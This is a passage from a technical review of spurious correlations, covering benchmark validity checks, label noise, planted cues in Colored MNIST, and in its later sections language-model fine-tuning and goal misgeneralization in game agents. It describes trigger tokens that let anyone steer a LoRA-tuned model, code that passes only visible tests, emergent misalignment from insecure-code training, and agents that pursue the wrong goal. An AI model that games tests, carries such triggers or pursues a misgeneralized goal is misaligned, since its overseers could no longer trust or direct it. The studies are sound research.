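Delzer and Bender also tested whether software could supply missing group labels. They used a tool that maps which parts of each image influenced the network and then clusters similar maps. The tool worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups were very unequal, the cases where labels would help most.

Methods based on explaining the network's decisions (the two ClArC methods and CFKD) generally did better than Group DRO and deep feature reweighting, and CFKD was the most consistent. However, Bender helped develop CFKD, and a teacher that can recognize the right class supplies much more information than a set of group labels. The study also applied Group DRO to networks that were already biased, although researchers usually use it from the start of training. The ranking is therefore most relevant to people who have a biased network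 and an expert who can review images.

### A checklist for a claimed improvement

1. What is the highest score the intended feature allows, and does the result exceed it?
2. Which data chose the settings, the stopping point and the length of any ordinary training beforehand? If it was test data, ERM needs the same access and the same number of attempts.
3. What range of settings did the researchers search, and would they have chosen it without knowing the answer?
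4. What does the method know that ERM doesn't, such as environments, group labels or a teacher's judgments? Would that information be available in practice?
5. Does the cue's relation to the label actually differ between the training environments?
6. Does the gain survive a change in the label noise or the alignment rate, including a setting where the intended feature is already the better predictor?
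7. Does the paper report loss as well as accuracy, and results for each test environment as well as their average?
8. How many conflicting examples did the validation data contain, and how much did the result vary when the researchers repeated the whole procedure, including the choice of settings?

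## Checking that a benchmark measures what it claims

Deep feature reweighting, or last-layer retraining, was the best of 22 methods for training a classifier on biased data when tested on Waterbirds, but the second-worst on NICO++, a benchmark of animals, plants and objects in settings such as grass, rock and water. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found this reversal in other researchers' published results. Scores varied by similar amounts on the two benchmarks (standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points), so the reversal didn't happen because one benchmark had become too easy.

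Part of the disagreement between benchmarks may be noise. Bell and colleagues list three worst-group scores on NICO++ from their own runs, 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78%, which equal 15, 16 and 17 out of 45. The worst groups therefore probably contain few test images, and a few answers could change how the methods rank. But results on Waterbirds and CelebA also agree only mildly, so small groups in NICO++ can't fully explain the disagreement.

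### Three checks

Bell and colleagues propose that a valid benchmark should pass three checks.

1. ERM must do worse on some groups than on others. The measure is the standard deviation of an ERM network's accuracy across groups.
2. Different methods must get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. The benchmark must agree more with similar benchmarks than with dissimilar ones about which methods work.

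If a benchmark fails the first check, a repair method has nothing to fix, and if it fails the second, it can't help anyone choose between methods. But groups can differ in difficulty even when the cue plays no part. To show this, Bell and colleagues built a control called Animals vs. Plants, in which the supposed cue is whether a photograph comes from Asia or Europe. A simple classifier did no better than chance at telling the continents apart, yet ERM's accuracy still had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across groups. The third check can catch such cases, but it needs a measure of how similar two benchmarks are.

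### Why the co-occurrence rate is not enough

One candidate is mutual information, which measures how much the cue reveals about the label:

I(Y; A) = Σ P(y, a) log [P(y, a) / (P(y) P(a))]

Here y is a label, a is a value of the cue, and the sum is over all combinations of y and a. The result is zero if the label and the cue are unrelated, and it rises with the alignment rate.

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard each feature is to learn. If a builder replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise, the background labels would still match the bird labels as often as before, but a network could no longer use the backgrounds. Mutual information also stays the same when the label and the cue are swapped, yet on colored digits that swap raised the accuracy of ordinary training from about 50% to almost 100%.

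Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained networks. The first uses ERM. The second gives each example a weight of N/N_g, where N is the size of the training set and N_g is the size of the example's group. In Waterbirds, this weight is about 86 for a waterbird on land and 1.4 for a landbird on land, which discourages the network from relying on the background. The statistic K compares the two networks on the worst test group:

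K = log [P(labels | images, reweighted network) / P(labels | images, ERM network)]

A high K means discouraging use of the cue makes the correct labels in that group much more probable. A K near or below zero means the cue is probably not the main difficulty. Judging by their size, the published values seem to be natural logarithms averaged over examples. If so, the K of 1.32 for Waterbirds means the reweighted network typically gives the right answer 3.7 times as much probability as the ERM network.

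K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the data. It rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA, fell when they hid the backgrounds behind noise, and rose when they hid the birds. Citybirds, their copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, had the same K as the original.

Replacing the reweighted network with one trained by Group DRO gave almost the same values of K (correlation 0.97). This is only partly reassuring, because Group DRO also reweights examples. Both methods may fail on a network that has memorized its exceptions, and K would then be low even though the cue does harm. K also requires group labels and becomes less informative as those labels contain more errors.

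### How the benchmarks scored

To apply the third check, Bell and colleagues measure how well each benchmark's scores correlate with the others' and whether this correlation falls as the difference in K grows. The last column below shows how much the correlation falls per unit of K. Higher values are better.

| Benchmark | Label and cue | K | Spread across groups, ERM | Spread across methods | Convergent validity |
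|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type; land or water | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | Bird type; city or country | 1.32 | 15.6 | 11.0 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | Blond hair; gender | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert | Finding on a chest X-ray; race and gender | 1.35 | 31.5 | 22.9 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment; group mentioned | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | Digit class; color | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
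| MetaShift | Cat or dog; indoors or outdoors | 0.18 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 0.15 |
| ImageNetBG | Object; background | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | Animal or plant; continent | 0.22 | 6.5 | 3.0 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | Relation between sentences; negation words | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three checks and that MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. The checks have no fixed pass mark, and the gap between passing and failing the second is small. Animals vs. Plants passes it with 3.0, and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.2.

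ImageNetBG uses the nine-class pictures that Xiao and colleagues collected. According to Bell and colleagues, it uses the unedited version, with no record of the backgrounds. If so, the test pictures have their usual backgrounds, and a network loses little accuracy by relying on them. When Xiao and colleagues swapped the backgrounds, they found that networks relied on them considerably. The problem therefore seems to be how ImageNetBG uses the pictures, rather than the pictures themselves.

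The evidence against MultiNLI is weaker. K depends on the type of network, and Bell and colleagues say that values from their text network and their image network aren't comparable. Only MultiNLI and CivilComments use the text network, so MultiNLI can be properly compared only with CivilComments. Waterbirds and Citybirds probably score high partly because they are near-copies of each other.

Colored MNIST has the largest spread across groups. A rule that used only color would be right on two groups and wrong on two, giving a standard deviation of 50 points. The measured 35.7 therefore indicates heavy reliance on color. Its K is still lower than Waterbirds', possibly because of label noise. With the original rates and ideal predictors, the two-bit model of shape and color gives a K of about 0.96. Even a perfect shape rule is wrong a quarter of the time, which limits how much discouraging the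 use of color can help.

Its slope of 0.24 means that its agreement with other benchmarks depends less on their similarity than Waterbirds' agreement does. Bell and colleagues suggest choosing a method for a new dataset by finding the valid benchmark with the closest K and taking the method that did best there. On MetaShift, this worked less well than taking the method with the best average over all valid benchmarks. The closest benchmark was Colored MNIST, whose best method scored 72.3% on MetaShift's worst group, while the method with the best average scored 80.0%.

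The closest-benchmark rule beat or tied both alternatives on five of the eight datasets tested. But on average it gained only 0.3 points over picking the method with the best average on all benchmarks, while averaging over only the valid benchmarks gained 0.8 points. These results therefore support discarding invalid benchmarks slightly more than matching on K.

### When higher accuracy simply carries over

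Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that carefully tuned ERM matched the specialized methods on DomainBed, their collection of seven datasets for testing models on new distributions. Across many such benchmarks, models with higher in-distribution accuracy also have higher out-of-distribution accuracy. Researchers call this "accuracy on the line" because the models fall close to a straight line when one accuracy is plotted against the other. Some take it as evidence that spurious correlations rarely matter in practice.

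Olawale Salaudeen, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues offer another explanation in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They argue that many popular benchmarks contain no harmful shift in the cue. According to Stanford HAI, they call a benchmark misspecified if a model that uses every correlation in its training data still does well on the test. They audited datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection of real-world shifts, and found that most still showed accuracy on the line.

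*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* states that a test is reliable only if the correlation between the cue and the label reverses or becomes sufficiently weaker relative to the noise.

Binary Colored MNIST shows how much weaker is sufficient. Let q again be the share of disagreements between shape and color in which a network follows shape. At the original noise and training rates, a network that reads every digit correctly has these expected accuracies:

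in-distribution: 0.85 − 0.10q
on a test set with color rate r: r + (0.75 − r)q.

| Color rate in the test | Color rule (q = 0) | Shape rule (q = 1) | As in-distribution accuracy rises, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 75% | rises |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | stays the same |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | falls |
| 10% | 10% | 75% | falls |

A test with a color rate of 80% differs from the training data, but the color rule is still the better choice. The shift becomes harmful only when the rate falls below 75%. On the original test, where the rate is 10%, a network loses 6.5 points of accuracy for each in-distribution point it gains from color. This reversed test therefore meets the condition, and by this calculation it should not show accuracy on the line.

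The choice of training environments also matters. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a fourth environment to the usual three, which have color rates of 90%, 80% and 10%, and holds out each one in turn for testing. The worst result was far below the typical one when the added environment had a color rate of 70%, but the gap nearly closed when it had a reversed rate of 20%. This is because training favors color when the average color rate is above 75% and shape when it is below. With the 10% environment held out, the average is 80% with the first addition and 63% with the second.

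When labels are clean, models can show accuracy on the line, a positive relation between training and test accuracy, even if the test contains a harmful shift. In the same idealized setting without label noise, following shape more often raises accuracy both in training and on a reversed test. A color rule might score 95% in training and 10% on the reversed test, while a shape rule scores 100% on both. The relation would be positive even though relying on color greatly lowers test accuracy. An inverse relation is still good evidence of a harmful shift.

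An average score can also hide a group of test images on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. If such a model gains 8 points on 45% of the images and loses 4 points on the other 55%, its overall score still rises by 1.4 points. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for such groups and found coherent ones, sometimes making up more than half of the test set. A search for images on which good models fail will turn up some by chance, so these groups are most convincing if models that weren't used in the search also do badly on them. Still, the result means that some benchmarks may contain a harmful shift that the overall score hides.

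### How label noise reverses the relation

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that label noise can turn the relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy from positive to negative. They trained networks of different widths on two-class colored digits until each network fit every training label, including the wrong ones. They tested the networks on correctly labeled digits with a weaker link between color and label. Networks with higher in-distribution accuracy did better on this test when label noise was low, but worse when it was high.

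The strength of the cue in this experiment is uncertain. Sanyal and colleagues say that color and label are correlated in 35% of the images in one training environment and 70% in the other. If the remaining images have the wrong color, color matches the label 52.5% of the time on average and is almost useless as a cue. If they have random colors, the average is about 76%.

In a second experiment, 90% of the training satellite images followed a fixed pairing of region and label. The researchers trained about 400 networks, some with 50% label noise, and tested them on images from later years. In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were inversely related only when the networks had memorized noisy labels. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when the networks had not fully memorized the noisy ones. With noisy labels but no planted region cue, there was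 almost no relation. The inverse relation thus seems to occur only when a cue, label noise and memorization are all present.

Sanyal and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. The relevant features can't account for a wrong label, so the classifier must put weight on irrelevant ones to memorize it. Suppose it uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. The new distribution shifts these features against their weights by γ on average, with random variation σ, and the classifier's original score for an example is at most C. The probability that the shift changes a positive answer to a negative one is then at least

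1 − exp[−k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)].

This lower bound is 3% for 25 irrelevant features, 43% for 50 and 86% for 100 when τ = M = σ = 1, γ = 0.25 and C = 5. More training data can reduce out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset contains more wrong labels to memorize. In simulations with 20% label noise, larger datasets lowered out-of-distribution accuracy while raising in-distribution accuracy.

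The simulations are a harsh test because the researchers aimed the shift against each trained classifier's weights. When they made the shift nearly perpendicular to the weights, the positive relation returned. The satellite experiment is better evidence that the reversal can occur without a shift tailored to the classifier.

### How biased real data is

A benchmark can pass all of these checks and still pose an unrealistic problem. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that real biases are usually weaker than planted ones and affect fewer examples. They define two measures. The magnitude of the bias for a cue value a compares the overall distribution of labels with the distribution among examples that have that value:

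magnitude(a) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / P(y | a)], summed over the labels y

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the cue value reveals nothing about the label. Prevalence is the share of examples whose cue value has a magnitude above some threshold θ:

prevalence = Σ P(a), summed over the values a with magnitude(a) > θ

For ten equally common digits with 95% alignment, every color has a magnitude of about 2.4, so the prevalence is 1. Kuang and colleagues set θ to 0.1 and found a prevalence of 1 for the standard benchmarks. Prevalence was 0.08 for gender and skateboards in COCO, a large collection of internet photographs. It was 0.15 for race and risk level in COMPAS, a dataset of scores that predict whether convicted people will reoffend.

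A bias can have low prevalence because its cue is rare. For example, a chest tube may strongly suggest a collapsed lung, but most X-rays show no tube, and the absence of a tube is weak evidence either way. Kuang and colleagues call examples without any biased value "bias-neutral". They prove that, with two labels and two cue values, both values can be strongly biased only if the cue and the label are about equally common. Benchmark builders usually ensure this, but it may not hold in real data.

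The contrast with real data is less clear than these figures suggest. Kuang and colleagues report in their appendix that heavy makeup and gender in CelebA follow the same pattern as the planted benchmarks. For the usual CelebA task of recognizing blond hair, the training counts give a magnitude of 0.18 for men and 0.03 for women. At a threshold of 0.1, only the men count as having a biased value, and the prevalence is 0.42. But these are two chosen pairs of attributes, so they can't establish how prevalent biases are in real data generally.

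Kuang and colleagues also used new versions of Colored MNIST to test how well repairs work against different kinds of bias. The scores below are accuracies on a balanced test set. The last column shows results for Nam and colleagues' method with Kuang and colleagues' modification.

| Training set | ERM | Nam and colleagues' method | With the modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten colors match a digit 98% of the time | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
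| One color matches a digit 98% of the time | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| All ten colors match a digit 50% of the time | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| No bias | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

The unmodified method beats ERM by 11 points on the usual kind of benchmark but loses to it by 22 to 27 points on the others. It works only if the first of its two networks learns little besides the cue, color. If most images are neutral, the first network also learns digits from them, and the second network then gives those useful images little weight. The modified method shuffles patches of each image before passing it to the first network, which destroys the digit's shape but keeps the color.

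Kuang and colleagues describe the second and third training sets as having low prevalence, but at the published threshold of 0.1, both have a prevalence of 1, like the standard benchmarks. By their formula, every color in the third set has a magnitude of 0.37. In the second, the nine other colors have a magnitude of about 0.29 if all colors are equally common, because each of them nearly rules out one digit. The experiment shows that the method depends on a particular kind of bias, but it doesn't reproduce the low prevalence measured in COCO and COMPAS.

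### Are colored digits too simple?

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) call Colored MNIST "over-simplistic" because its cue is nothing like the complex backgrounds in real photographs. They want benchmarks to have realistic images with detailed backgrounds, more than two classes, similar-looking classes that each contain varied images, several training environments, and several levels of difficulty. Their own benchmark, made of generated pictures of dogs, follows this list.

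All six methods tested reached 98% to 99% in-distribution accuracy on these pictures, so ordinary test scores were almost useless for predicting which would do well on new backgrounds. Their average out-of-distribution accuracy across the six versions of the benchmark ranged from 60.6% to 71.9% with ResNet-18 and from 70.2% to 77.5% with the larger ResNet-50.

Even with more realistic pictures, the ranking of methods changed with the network. MMD-AAE came first with ResNet-18, but with ResNet-50 it scored within a tenth of a point of ERM, which came last. IRM rose from last to fourth. Lynch and colleagues chose which dogs to pair with which backgrounds partly by how badly ERM did, so their benchmark passes the first of Bell and colleagues' checks partly by design. The size of ERM's failure on it is therefore weak evidence of how often ERM fails on unselected photographs.

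### What a planted cue can settle

Researchers still use colored digits because they know exactly what they put in the data. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a version that varies both the color rate and the angle of the digits between environments. Because both are known, the experiment can test whether a method keeps using shape as the training environments become more varied.

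Known rates also let researchers tell when a goal is unattainable. *FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that do machine learning research, includes a task to improve out-of-distribution accuracy on Colored MNIST while maintaining in-domain accuracy. With the original noise and color rates, these aims conflict, because switching from color to shape lowers in-domain accuracy by 10 points. An agent that lost those points might have found the intended solution. Nobody could work out this conflict in advance on photographs with unknown cues.

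This control makes planted cues well suited to refuting general claims. If someone claims that a method removes reliance on any easy cue without needing to know what it is, one simple dataset where it fails disproves the claim. The recolored digits of Kuang and colleagues do this for a method that had looked successful on the usual version, as the counterexample of Kamath and colleagues did for IRM's practical penalty. Simple images help here because blurry photographs or uncertain labels can't explain the failure. The method must still fail when its settings are chosen fairly, and the failure doesn't refute a narrower claim, such as that the method works on photographs with a network pretrained on ImageNet.

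Success on a biased benchmark is weak evidence that a method can handle spurious correlations in general. The method may do well because its assumptions match how the builder planted the spurious cue, and a benchmark with only one kind of cue can't show whether that is the reason.

The defense therefore resolves the complaint that colored digits are too simple, as long as researchers use them to look for failures. It also applies to part of the objection about magnitude and prevalence, because a builder can vary both, although few benchmarks do. The builder can also make sure the test includes a harmful shift by setting how often color matches the label. But control over one dataset doesn't explain why methods rank differently on others. Someone choosing a method for chest X-rays still needs test X-rays in which the suspected cue appears without the diagnosis, or the diagnosis without the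 cue.

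## Applying the design to language models and game-playing agents

Researchers also plant cues in the training data of language models and game-playing agents. As with colored digits, the cue matches the label in training but not in the test. A network that learns digits from scratch starts with no knowledge of shapes or colors, but a language model has already learned from a huge amount of text in a stage called pretraining. It can therefore tell Spanish from English and praise from complaint before the experiment begins. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, then largely determines which of these distinctions the model uses.

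Researchers can also state the task in a language model's prompt, the text the model receives as input. The output may be a paragraph or a series of game moves instead of one class from a fixed list. This makes scoring harder, because a cue can change a paragraph without making it wrong.

### When two features always agree

If the cue matches the label in every training example, the cue and the intended rule fit the training data equally well, and a test on examples where they conflict measures which one the model uses.

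In 2026, researchers measured such preferences for 37 features of text. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to sort passages into two classes. In one case, the first class contained only code with Spanish text, and the second contained only English prose. When they tested the model on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted them by language.

The researchers could build suitable passages for 663 of the 666 possible pairs of features. They ran each pair both ways around, for example also setting English code against Spanish prose, which made 1,326 contests. To score a contest, they took the logarithm of the odds the model gave to one class over the other, averaged over the two kinds of conflicting passage. They found that they could give each feature a single strength s, so that the score for features A and B is roughly

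score(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

The strengths work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. To test this, the researchers fitted the strengths without one pair of features, predicted that pair's result, and repeated this for every pair. The feature with the higher strength won in 92.4% of pairs for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes, which are linear classifiers trained on a fixed model's internal activations.

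The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (going along with a user's mistaken claim) were among the weakest. Someone who trains a lie detector on imperfect data could therefore end up detecting writing style instead. After training on emotional lies and neutral truths, the model classified a neutral passage made up entirely of false sentences with the truths, at odds of about 270 to 1.

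A short calculation shows why one number per feature works for probes. Suppose one feature shifts the average activations by +a or −a and the other by +b or −b, where a and b are vectors. The two training classes then have averages a + b and −a − b, so the probe scores a passage by how far its activations point in the direction a + b. A conflicting passage has the average a − b, and its score is

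(a − b) · (a + b) = |a|² − |b|².

The probe relies on whichever feature shifts the activations more. The size of this shift was much worse at predicting which feature a fine-tuned model would rely on.

Some results don't fit the idea that each feature has a single strength. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident passages were happy and hesitant ones were sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

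The researchers also broke the perfect correlation by adding conflicting passages, labeled by the weaker feature. The number of these passages mattered, but their share of the training set did not. In another experiment, they added only one of the two conflicting combinations, such as English code, and tested the model on the other. This worked in 69% of cases but failed systematically when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7. Most failures involved safety-related behaviors such as lying.

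The researcher who wrote up the study puts the chance that the overall story is correct at about 80%, but thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong. An automated system ran many of the experiments, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The biggest concern is that a language model wrote most of the passages. Still, the ranking held up fairly well in four larger models, whose fine-tuning results had correlations of 0.82 to 0.92 with this model's.

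### Naming a feature in the prompt

When the data can't show which feature is intended, a prompt can specify it. In the same study, the researchers told the model which feature to use and to ignore every other property of the text. The instruction moved the fine-tuned model toward the named feature in the large majority of cases. It hardly affected a probe that averaged activations over the passage, so it seems to have changed the model's answers without changing how the model represented the text.

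Naming the cue during training can also help, which is more surprising. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned the model Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each prompt contained a review and a list of its topics, such as food or ambiance. The researchers selected the training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a rating of 3 or 4 and the others always had 0, 1 or 2. In the test set, reviews that mentioned ambiance had lower ratings than the rest. (*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a similar set, with 4,038 training reviews and 4,279 test reviews that break the pattern.)

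The ambiance tag narrows down the label but, unlike the color of a digit, doesn't determine it. A model could use the tag to choose between high and low ratings, then use the wording to pick the exact number. It could get every training review right this way, but it would get every test review wrong if the correlation between tag and rating were completely reversed.

Wichers and colleagues added a sentence to every training prompt stating that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment than others, and left it out when testing. They tried six wordings and averaged the results over at least 10 training runs. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost by training on biased reviews. Even the worst did substantially better than ordinary training followed by a test prompt saying that reviews in any category can have any rating. Sentences about food or shoe size worked much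 less well, so the sentence had to name the right cue.

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, explains on its Alignment Science Blog that such a prompt removes the pressure to learn the unwanted behavior. If the model already follows the cue because the prompt tells it to, training has less reason to change the model itself. Wichers and colleagues express this as a rough formula:

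change in reliance without the sentence = k × (reliance that the training data reward − initial reliance with the sentence)

Here k is the share of the change from training that carries over to prompts without the sentence. Suppose the training data reward a reliance of 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the model starts at 10. Ordinary training would raise it to 80. If the sentence alone raises reliance to 60, training has to add only 20. With k = 0.8, reliance without the sentence rises by 16 and ends at 26.

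The formula implies that the more a sentence makes the untrained model rely on the cue, the better it should work. On the restaurant reviews, the two were correlated at 0.90 across the sentences tested, so a researcher can compare wordings before training. The correlations were weaker, between 0.57 and 0.69, in three other experiments on unwanted behaviors such as writing code that passes only the visible tests.

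Models trained with this method can still use the cue. When a test prompt included an instruction to rate ambiance reviews higher, models trained with the extra sentence relied on the cue more than those trained without that sentence.

In a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on two features that always occurred together. Every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish," which accounted for the language, the model learned to write in capitals but still answered in English.

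Part of the benefit may come simply from using different prompts in training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026) report in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can stop a learned trait, including a wanted one, from appearing when the prompt is absent. The poor results with food and shoe size suggest that the change of prompt was not the main reason for the improvement on restaurant reviews, but any test of the method needs controls like these.

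Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* also finds that the wanted trait weakens under ordinary prompts. It proposes training on some examples that show only the wanted trait, with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted one. Having 5% clean examples, repeated until they made up 25% of the training data, was enough for good results. This makes the method less convenient, because someone has to find examples free of the cue.

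### When the cue is in the answer

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested spurious cues in longer answers. Their tasks were answering questions about a document, solving math word problems, and writing text that follows stated constraints. They made nine kinds of training data, each with the spurious pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples.

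The experiment used three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) teach it to favor good answers over bad ones. Training each model with each method on all nine datasets at both rates produced 162 trained models. The table shows accuracy at the 10% rate and then at the 90% rate, averaged over the three models.

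| Pattern in the good answers | SFT | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: contain a certain word | 46.6% → 46.9% | 31.1% → 30.6% | 30.5% → 30.7% |
| Documents: contain a date | 39.9% → 42.3% | 30.4% → 31.7% | 31.1% → 30.2% |
| Documents: come from the later part of the text | 43.9% → 32.0% | 30.2% → 29.0% | 30.5% → 30.1% |
| Documents: all say "no answer" (narrow) | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.7% → 20.0% | 30.9% → 28.4% |
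| Math: contain a certain word | 55.1% → 56.7% | 80.2% → 80.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% |
| Math: lie between 1 and 5 (narrow) | 53.8% → 64.3% | 80.0% → 75.1% | 78.7% → 77.9% |
| Constraints: length limit, fixed last word | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 0.2% | 3.9% → 4.2% |
| Constraints: banned word, fixed last word | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.2% → 0.6% | 11.9% → 13.3% |
| Constraints: only three different words (narrow) | 38.5% → 32.9% | 38.4% → 39.9% | 40.1% → 37.1% |

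Raising the rate lowered accuracy in 12 of the 27 comparisons and increased it in 13. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that a higher rate often hurts but sometimes makes little difference or helps.

This conclusion depends on the type of data. In the three datasets marked as narrow, the training examples cover only an unusual part of the task and contain no planted cue. These datasets account for six of the seven drops of more than 2 points. The other drop occurred when the answers were always in the later part of the document, which also narrows the data. The planted words, dates and sentence endings hardly affected accuracy.

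One likely reason is that the cue is in the answer. A model might learn to add dates to its answers, but an answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct. Measuring accuracy alone would miss this habit, so the test should also count how often the model adds dates. The test differs from a reversed test, where following the cue usually gives the wrong label.

According to Shuieh and colleagues, the bad answers never contain the planted cue, so the training data have no conflicting pairs, in which the cue would point to the bad answer. The 10% and 90% rates are therefore the shares of pairs in which the good answer contains the cue, not alignment rates. A rule that picks the answer with the cue, and guesses when neither answer has it, would choose the good answer in 55% of pairs at the lower rate and 95% at the higher one.

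The comparison between methods is also uncertain because SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO and KTO made one pass at learning rates several times lower. SFT probably changed the models more, which could explain why its scores moved most. Models trained with DPO and KTO scored between 29% and 32% on document questions, except after training mostly on "no answer." They may appear robust partly because they learned little from the data.

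A planted word can have a much larger effect when it is in the prompt and the model outputs a class. *LoRA Users Beware* (2025) tested this with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of parameters. If a single token (a word or part of a word) per prompt was correlated with the class, the model could come to rely mainly on that token. Anyone who knew the token could then control the model's answer by adding it to a prompt. The experiments covered three families of language models and four datasets.

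Planted correlations can also make models less likely to say "I don't know" when they should. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tested models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters while varying the strength of a correlation. The questions covered 5,000 people the models had learned about and 5,000 they had not, for whom the right answer was "I don't know." With stronger correlations, the models gave fewer correct facts about the first group and said "I don't know" less often about the second. A test that covered only the first group would have missed the second effect.

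In some datasets, the cue is a manner or attitude present in every answer. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, apply this idea to emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated topics. They argue that the training data pair the task with a malicious persona and that the model learns both. In an earlier experiment they cite, the same insecure code did not have this effect when the data presented it as teaching material.

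Their repair fine-tunes the model twice. After the first round, they find the main direction in which each adapted part of the model changed, written as a matrix uvᵀ. They then start again from the original model and remove that direction from every gradient g:

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

The method removed all the measured misalignment from a coding model with 32 billion parameters, and the model still performed 98% as well on the task as it did after ordinary fine-tuning. When the training data was bad medical advice, the method reduced misalignment about fivefold. It needs no labels for the cue, but it assumes that the persona changes the model more strongly and consistently than the task does. If the task causes the largest change, the method could remove part of what the developer wanted to teach.

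### Agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives rewards for its actions, and training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. Here the intended feature is whatever earns the reward, and a cue is anything that usually occurs with it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so moving right and getting the coin led to the same reward.

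When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It still avoided enemies and obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was pursuing the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. They separately counted how often the agent died or got stuck, much as a control on unbiased digits separates reliance on color from difficulty reading the digits.

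Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and more randomization helped further. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins everywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could appear. This agent, by contrast, kept relying on location until the area was quite large.

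Another maze experiment tested color against shape. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, and the researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. As with the pairs of text features, nothing in the training data favored either choice, so the result shows a preference rather than an error.

It can also be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. In ordinary CoinRun levels, for example, moving right looks the same as going to the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different cue from the part that chooses actions.

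Unlike a pretrained language model, the CoinRun agent may never have learned to recognize the intended feature. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let an agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations, and found signs that its internal state did not represent the coin at all. If so, telling the agent to get the coin would not help, and retraining only its last layer probably would not either.

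*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that generalized to the correct goal after it continued learning on levels with moved coins. It received no rewards on those levels. This is a weaker test of generalization than one in which the agent never trains on such levels.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how many conflicting levels (levels that separate the intended goal from the cue) an agent needs. They built three maze games and varied the share of these levels from 0.001% to 10%.

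| Game | Intended goal | Cue | Share at which ordinary training learned the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | The top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | The dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Keys | About 10% |

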